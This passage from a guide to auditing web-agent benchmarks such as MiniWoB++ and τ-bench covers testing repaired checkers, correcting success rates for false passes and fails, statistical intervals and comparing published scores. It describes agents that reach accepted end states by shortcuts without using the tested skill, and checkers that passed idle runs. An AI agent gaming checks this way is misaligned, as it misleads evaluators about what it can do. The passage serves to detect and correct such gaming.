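A partial answer is that a route check can be much looser than a list of expected actions. On scroll-text, a check that the end of the text is in view accepts scrolling by wheel, scroll bar or keyboard. The designer can also state the required step in the instruction, as in the café task, where an agent that ignored the filter didn't do everything it was told. Often the designer can make the shortcut useless, as with the text that loads late, so the checker doesn't have to judge the route.

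Sometimes the user also cares how the agent reached the result. Im cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, which found that 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to data broke company policy even though the final database was correct. An airline wouldn't want those runs, but a check that looks only at the final database would pass them.

None of this removes the objection entirely, and for most MiniWoB++ pages a route check isn't worth the false fails it would cause. It makes sense when a page is meant to test one interaction and the auditor can't close the shortcut any other way. Use-slider is a good candidate if the evaluator wants to make a claim about an agent's ability to drag.

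### Testing the repaired checker

A repair is new code and can have its own faults, so the auditor needs to test it with some runs that must pass and some that must fail.

The program in the Farama Foundation's tutorial can serve as a model for a reference solution. After its last click, it checks that the episode has ended with a reward of at least 0. An auditor should require a reward above 0, because 0 isn't a pass. The scroll-text task should have a reference solution for each legitimate way to scroll (wheel, scroll bar and keyboard).

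A repaired check must fail trivial agents and the original shortcut. MiniWeb's annotators tested each checker against an empty run and against one that gave the right answer without doing anything. Pham-Dinh and colleagues then added a harder test, cutting off recordings of successful human runs just before the last required step. The rule-based checkers rejected every empty run but wrongly passed 6 of 182 truncated recordings.

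These checkers were right in 98.9% of all test cases. That figure doesn't measure false fails, because the researchers used only recordings that the checkers already accepted. They excluded 119 of the 369 human recordings because the current checker rejected them, some for good reasons, such as a task that had changed since it was recorded. An auditor should look at every rejected reference run before deciding that the recording is at fault.

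It is also worth breaking the checker on purpose, to find out whether the tests would notice. For the repaired scroll-text page, the auditor could plant these faults one at a time:

| Planted fault | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|
| Every submission passes | Press Submit immediately |
| The checker ignores the scroll condition | Type the right word without scrolling |
| The checker ignores the word | Scroll to the end and type a wrong word |
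| The checker rejects a harmless trailing space | Submit an honest answer with a space after it |
| The scroll flag carries over to the next episode | Run the shortcut straight after an honest run |
| An error inside the checker counts as a pass | Cause an error and look at the reward |

If a planted fault changes no test result, the tests have a gap.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, tried this method on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a small artificial benchmark. Some tests checked that an idle run failed and that a reference solution and an answer with an acceptable alternative spelling both passed. Other tests checked for side effects, such as a verdict that depended on the order of the runs. Chen planted 21 faults of seven kinds in each of the three checkers. Of the 63 faults, 57 demonstrably changed the checker's behavior, and the tests caught 54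 of those. Since Chen designed the faults, this doesn't show how many unknown faults the tests would catch.

All three misses involved the same fault, each in a different checker. The checker suppressed its own internal errors, so the test for errors detected none and recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. An auditor should treat that result as unresolved, not as a pass.

The method also found a real fault. τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct result by resetting the database and running the reference solution in it, then leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which computes the score once and doesn't look at the database again. Chen's software scored each run a second time after the session had ended, so it often compared the reference solution with itself and could pass an agent that had only said goodbye.

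Correcting this lowered the overall success rate on 4,320 episodes from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place (98.0%) to third (about 64%), and Qwen3.7-Plus moved up to first (73.1%).

Chen couldn't repeat the episodes exactly because the models may have changed, so he or she made the correction by replaying the recorded actions on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The same approach would work for many MiniWoB++ repairs if the auditor has saved the page's version, random content and scroll positions.

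Rescoring old runs also shows which verdicts a repair changes, and a person should read those runs. WebArena Verified needs this comparison because it revised the answers and checkers. Correcting a reference answer can turn a false fail into a pass, as in Gan and colleagues' audit of WebArena-Lite, and a stricter text comparison can turn a false pass into a fail. These changes can cancel out in the average score, so an unchanged average doesn't mean the repair had no effect.

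## Reporting and reading a success rate

An audited benchmark score includes at least the success rate recorded by the checkers and an estimate of how often the agent succeeded by using the skill under test. Both are uncertain, and readers can compare them with another agent's results only if both agents were tested in the same way.

### A worked correction

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator runs an agent on 125 MiniWoB++ task pages, five times each, and the checkers pass 560 of the 625 episodes, or 89.6%. Reviewers pick 100 of the passes at random, each from a different page, and look at how the agent reached the goal state. The agent used the skill the page is meant to test in 88 of them, sometimes through a valid alternative method, and took a shortcut in the other 12.

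The estimated share of shortcuts among the passes is therefore 12%, but a different sample of 100 might have contained 9 or 16. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range. If p is the observed share, n the number of passes reviewed and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.12 and n = 100, this is (0.139 ± 0.067) / 1.038, or about 7% to 20%. The share of all episodes that the agent passed by using the skill is then

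0.896 × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 79%,

with a range from 0.896 × 0.80 ≈ 72% to 0.896 × 0.93 ≈ 83%.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer here but fails when p is close to 0 or 1. If the reviewers had found no shortcuts in the 100 passes they checked, its width would be zero, wrongly implying that all 560 passes were clean. The Wilson interval would still allow for shortcuts in up to 3.7% of passes. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated evaluations with three runs of each task setup. The textbook interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval came close to the intended 95%.

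The 79% measures what the agent demonstrated, which may be less than it can do. An agent that typed a date might also have been able to use the calendar, and a rerun with typing blocked could test this. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers were right and that few passes were lucky guesses. If either assumption is wrong, the figure needs the corrections given earlier.

### False fails push the other way

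Suppose the reviewers also read all 65 failures. In eight, the agent did the task properly and the checker rejected it. Another five are all the episodes of one broken page that nobody could complete. The 625 episodes now divide as follows, with the first two rows estimated from the sample:

| Checker's verdict | What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The agent used the skill | 493 |
| Pass | The agent took a shortcut | 67 |
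| Fail | The agent did the task properly | 8 |
| Fail | The page was broken | 5 |
| Fail | The agent failed | 52 |

The eight false fails count as successes, and the broken page drops out of the total, so the corrected rate is

(493 + 8) / (625 − 5) ≈ 81%,

with a range of about 74% to 85%.

For a strong agent, false fails matter less than shortcuts because there are few failures to correct. For a weaker agent, false fails can matter more. If the checkers had passed only 250 episodes, the same error rates would give about 30 shortcuts and 46 false fails, and correcting both would raise the success rate from 40% to about 43%. An auditor who reviewed only the passes would have lowered it to 35%.

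A correction estimated for one agent shouldn't be applied to another. Chen found a fault when the scoring software checked τ-bench runs a second time. It had inflated the agents' scores by 24 to 34 points, so subtracting an average would have left some scores too high and others too low. Inflation from shortcuts probably varies at least as much, since agents differ in whether they notice and take them.

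### Five episodes of one page are not five separate tests

An agent that can't operate a slider will probably fail all five episodes of use-slider, so the fifth failure adds little information. A calculation that treats the 625 episodes as independent therefore overstates the score's precision.

A standard formula for the effective number of independent episodes is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total, m is the number of episodes per page, and ρ measures how alike the episodes of one page are. If ρ is 0, all 625 count. If ρ is 1, the five episodes always agree and only 125 count.

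Favreau and colleagues' published results for their phone agent on 62 MobileMiniWoB++ pages give a rough estimate of ρ. They ran each page twice, and the agent passed 70.2% of episodes. If the two runs were independent, about 42% of the pages would have had one pass and one failure. Only 21% did, which gives a ρ of about 0.5. At that value, the 625 episodes in the invented example carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the checkers' 89.6% widens from 87–92% to 85–93%.

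The wider interval applies to claims about other pages of the same kind. The uncertainty is much smaller for claims about how the agent would do on the same pages with new random content. Shaw and colleagues tested Pix2Act three times on its 59 pages, with 100 new episodes per page each time, and it scored 96.2, 96.4 and 96.1. Chen likewise treats tasks as the right unit for claims about a suite of tasks but not for claims about episodes.

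The bootstrap is more flexible than the formula. The evaluator draws a new set of tasks at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task the same way and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. If the evaluator skips the first step, the interval can miss the true score far more often than it should. In a simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, based on a suite of phone apps, redrawing only the runs produced intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Redrawing the apps' data and appearance as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the tasks too raised it to 95%.

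The choice of statistical method can decide whether an improvement looks real. Favreau and colleagues later changed their agent and gained 7.1 points on the 92 pages of MobileMiniWoB++, or 13 more passes out of 184. Their significance test gave p = 0.035, which most readers would accept as evidence of an improvement, but it appears to treat the 184 pairs of episodes as independent. Their bootstrap, which resamples tasks, gives an interval from −0.5 to +14.7 points, so it doesn't rule out that the changes made no difference.

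An agent that finds a shortcut on a page will often take it every time, so a reviewed sample with 12 shortcuts from three pages is weaker evidence about the whole suite than one with 12 from 12 pages. This is why the reviewers in the example took each pass from a different page. If some pages have many more passes than others, reviewers should weight each reviewed pass by the total number of passes on its page.

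### Why published scores are hard to compare

HTML-T5++, a model with 3 billion parameters from 2023, scored 95.2% on MiniWoB, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.7% in 2026. The two models were trained and tested differently, so these scores don't show that the older one is the better web agent. In *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) trained HTML-T5++ on 282,000 recorded episodes of MiniWoB tasks and reported its average success rate on 56 tasks. Lù and Reddy used 125 task types and did not train Gemini for the test.

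The choice of pages alone can change a score by several points. Favreau and colleagues report results for three versions of their agent on all 92 pages and on the subset of 62 that an earlier paper used. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the success rate on the other 30 pages.

| Version | 62 pages | All 92 pages | The other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no added checks | 50.0% | 46.7% | 40% |
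| One agent with added checks | 78.2% | 70.7% | 55% |
| Several agents with added checks | 70.2% | 64.1% | 52% |

All three versions score higher on the smaller set, and the best version gains the most. A rival that reported 68% on all 92 pages would appear to trail that version's 78.2% by about ten points, although the gap on the same pages is under three points.

Researchers have tried to work around missing results. Humphreys and colleagues compared CC-Net with the best published score on each page, whichever agent had achieved it. This is a demanding standard, but no single agent had met it. *SeeClick* (2024), which presents an agent that works from screenshots, averages each rival's published scores over the pages on which both that rival and SeeClick were tested. Each comparison with SeeClick therefore covers the same pages, but the averages for two rivals in the same table may cover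 different ones.

The action space often determines which pages are left out. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) drops every page that requires text entry, removes typing, and divides the screen into a 32 by 32 grid of places to click. An average success rate from that setup doesn't measure how well an agent fills in forms.

Limits on steps and time vary too. *SeeClick* allows 30 actions per task, three times BrowserGym's limit. Favreau and colleagues replaced a limit of 30 agent steps with one of 400 internal steps and half an hour. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone apps, their agent succeeded in 193 of 232 runs (83%), but 35 of those successful runs used more actions than the benchmark's own limit allows. Enforcing that limit would have lowered the success rate to 68%, unless the agent had found quicker routes.

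Evaluations also differ in how they handle invalid actions. In *AdaPlanner* (2023), which tests an agent that revises its plans, an invalid action fails the episode, while BrowserGym shows the agent an error message and lets it try again. Even papers that report similar-looking numbers can define success differently. Liu and colleagues count only a full reward of 1. Shaw and colleagues report average scores and note that most earlier work reported the share of episodes with a positive reward. The two measures are interchangeable only on pages without partial credit.

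Success rates also depend on how an evaluator combines repeated attempts. The version of Favreau and colleagues' agent that passed 70.2% of episodes attempted each of the 62 pages twice, for 124 episodes in total. It passed 80.6% of the pages at least once, a measure called pass@2 (or pass@k for k attempts), and 59.7% both times. The 100% on AndroidWorld in the title of their paper is the agent's pass@3. Its average success rate was 98.0%, and it passed 94.0% of the tasks in all three attempts.

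D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for agents that operate software. It comes from programming, where somebody can test several candidate programs and keep the one that works. But if an agent books the wrong flight on its first attempt, a correct second attempt doesn't undo the booking.

They also show what pass@k measures when a task always starts in the same state. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent k times, saves one successful recording for each task where there is one, and then replays those recordings without looking at the screen. If p is the agent's chance of passing a task in one attempt, the replay passes that task with probability

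1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which is exactly the agent's pass@k. On OSWorld, such a script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the 70.6% of Claude Opus 4.6, which had produced the recordings. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script's score fell to 6.9%. A replay should fail on most MiniWoB++ pages for the same reason.

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues built BrowserGym partly to end this confusion, but a shared framework helps only when evaluators also use the same settings. Comparisons are therefore safest within one paper. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) tests a small add-on that picks some actions directly, so the model doesn't have to write them out. Its 4-billion-parameter agent scored 53.1% on MiniWoB++, within 0.2 points of the same agent without the add-on, and took less time per step. This is good evidence that the add-on does little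 harm on these pages. Qwen3.5-4B scored 61.1% in Lù and Reddy's tests, but that result comes from a different paper, so it doesn't show that the agent with the add-on is worse.

### What a high score predicts

In 2023, Furuta and colleagues tested whether agents that could do single MiniWoB tasks could also do several in a row. They built CompWoB, a set of 50 tasks that each combine two to eight of the originals, most of them easy. One task is to select some checkboxes, enter a password, and then close a dialog box. The agent has to complete every part to pass. The agents had seen examples of the single tasks but not of the combinations.

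| Type of agent | Single tasks | Combinations | Combinations, instructions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models with prompts and examples | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Models trained on the single tasks | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

In the last column, the order of the steps is the same but the wording is harder, as in "do B after doing A". HTML-T5++, the best of the trained models, fell from 95.2% on single tasks to 61.5% on combinations.

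The drop in the first row is too large to come from small errors adding up. An agent with an independent 94% chance of passing each part would pass 88% of two-part tasks and 61% of eight-part tasks, so its average should have been well above 24.9%. The agents often failed by skipping steps. Synapse had the highest single-task score, 98.5%, but its designers had written specialized prompts for each kind of task. For a date picker, the prompts turn the requested date into a list of clicks, including how many times to go back a month. Synapse's score therefore depends partly on its designers' knowledge of the page.

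Single-task scores still partly predicted success on combined tasks. The product of the separate success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with the success rate on the combination. Replacing GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4 raised the best prompted agent's success rate from 28.7% to 56.0%. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would score on CompWoB.

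More recently, Pham-Dinh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,100 short examples, mostly of single interactions such as setting a filter. On sites it hadn't seen, its success rate on single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. Its success rate barely changed on whole tasks and fell on three outside benchmarks. The agent had learned to stop after one interaction.

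The researchers then added a planner, an untrained copy of the model that breaks a task into short instructions and passes them to the agent one at a time.

| Setup | New MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Trained agent | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Planner with untrained agent | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
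| Planner with trained agent | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

With the planner, training improved the results on all four. The interaction skills carried over to live sites, but the agent could use them there only when the planner decided what to do next. A high score on single interactions is therefore evidence of one skill that a working web agent needs.

In Lù and Reddy's results, MiniWoB scores predict which model will do better, but not by how much, on harder benchmarks such as WorkArena++, which consists of longer tasks in office software.

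| Model | MiniWoB | WebArena | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7% | 51.2% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.1% | 42.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.9% | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 31.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.1% | 24.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

All three benchmarks rank the six models in the same order, but the top two on MiniWoB differ by only about four episodes, so their order there could easily be luck. On WorkArena++, one of these two models scores twice as high as the other. The low scores are more informative. The smallest model fails most of the simple pages and almost everything else, as expected of an agent that can't reliably click and type.

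Gains on a realistic benchmark can be narrow too. On WebArena, the add-on in *Why Generate a Click?* raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 34.8% to 41.8% on 47 tasks that followed the same templates as its training tasks. The 127 tasks with new templates contributed nothing to its overall gain. Even an agent that does well on new templates has been tested only on requests that researchers wrote in advance. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such fixed benchmarks diverge substantially from evaluations in which users choose the tasks.

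### What to disclose

A report of a MiniWoB++ score should state:

- the names and version of the task pages, and why any were left out
- everything the agent could see and every action it could take
- the limits on steps and time, and which episodes the evaluator reran after a crash
- the number of episodes per page, and whether the score is an average or counts the best of several attempts
- the rule that turns a reward into a pass
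- any training or prompt-writing that used the same pages
- the scores of trivial agents on the same pages
- how many passes and failures people reviewed, what they found, and an interval that allows for repeated runs of the same page

Favreau and colleagues do much of this well. They list seven ways their MobileMiniWoB++ setup differs from the original and count the episodes that their changes to the success rule affected.

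The invented agent's result can be reported in two sentences: "The agent passed 560 of 625 episodes (89.6%, 95% interval 85–93%). We reviewed 100 of the passes and all 65 failures, and estimate that the agent succeeded by using the skill under test in about 81% of valid episodes (74–85%, counting only uncertainty from sampling the passes)."

| Score | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Checkers' pass rate | The agent reaches the accepted end states this often with this interface |
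| Rate corrected for shortcuts and false fails | The agent has shown the intended skills this often on these pages |
| Passed at least once in k attempts | The agent can sometimes do the task, which is useful if failed attempts are harmless and easy to spot |
| Passed in all k attempts | The agent does the task reliably |
| Score after training on the same pages | The agent has learned these pages |
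| Score on unfamiliar sites with several steps per task | The agent can combine its skills on sites like those |
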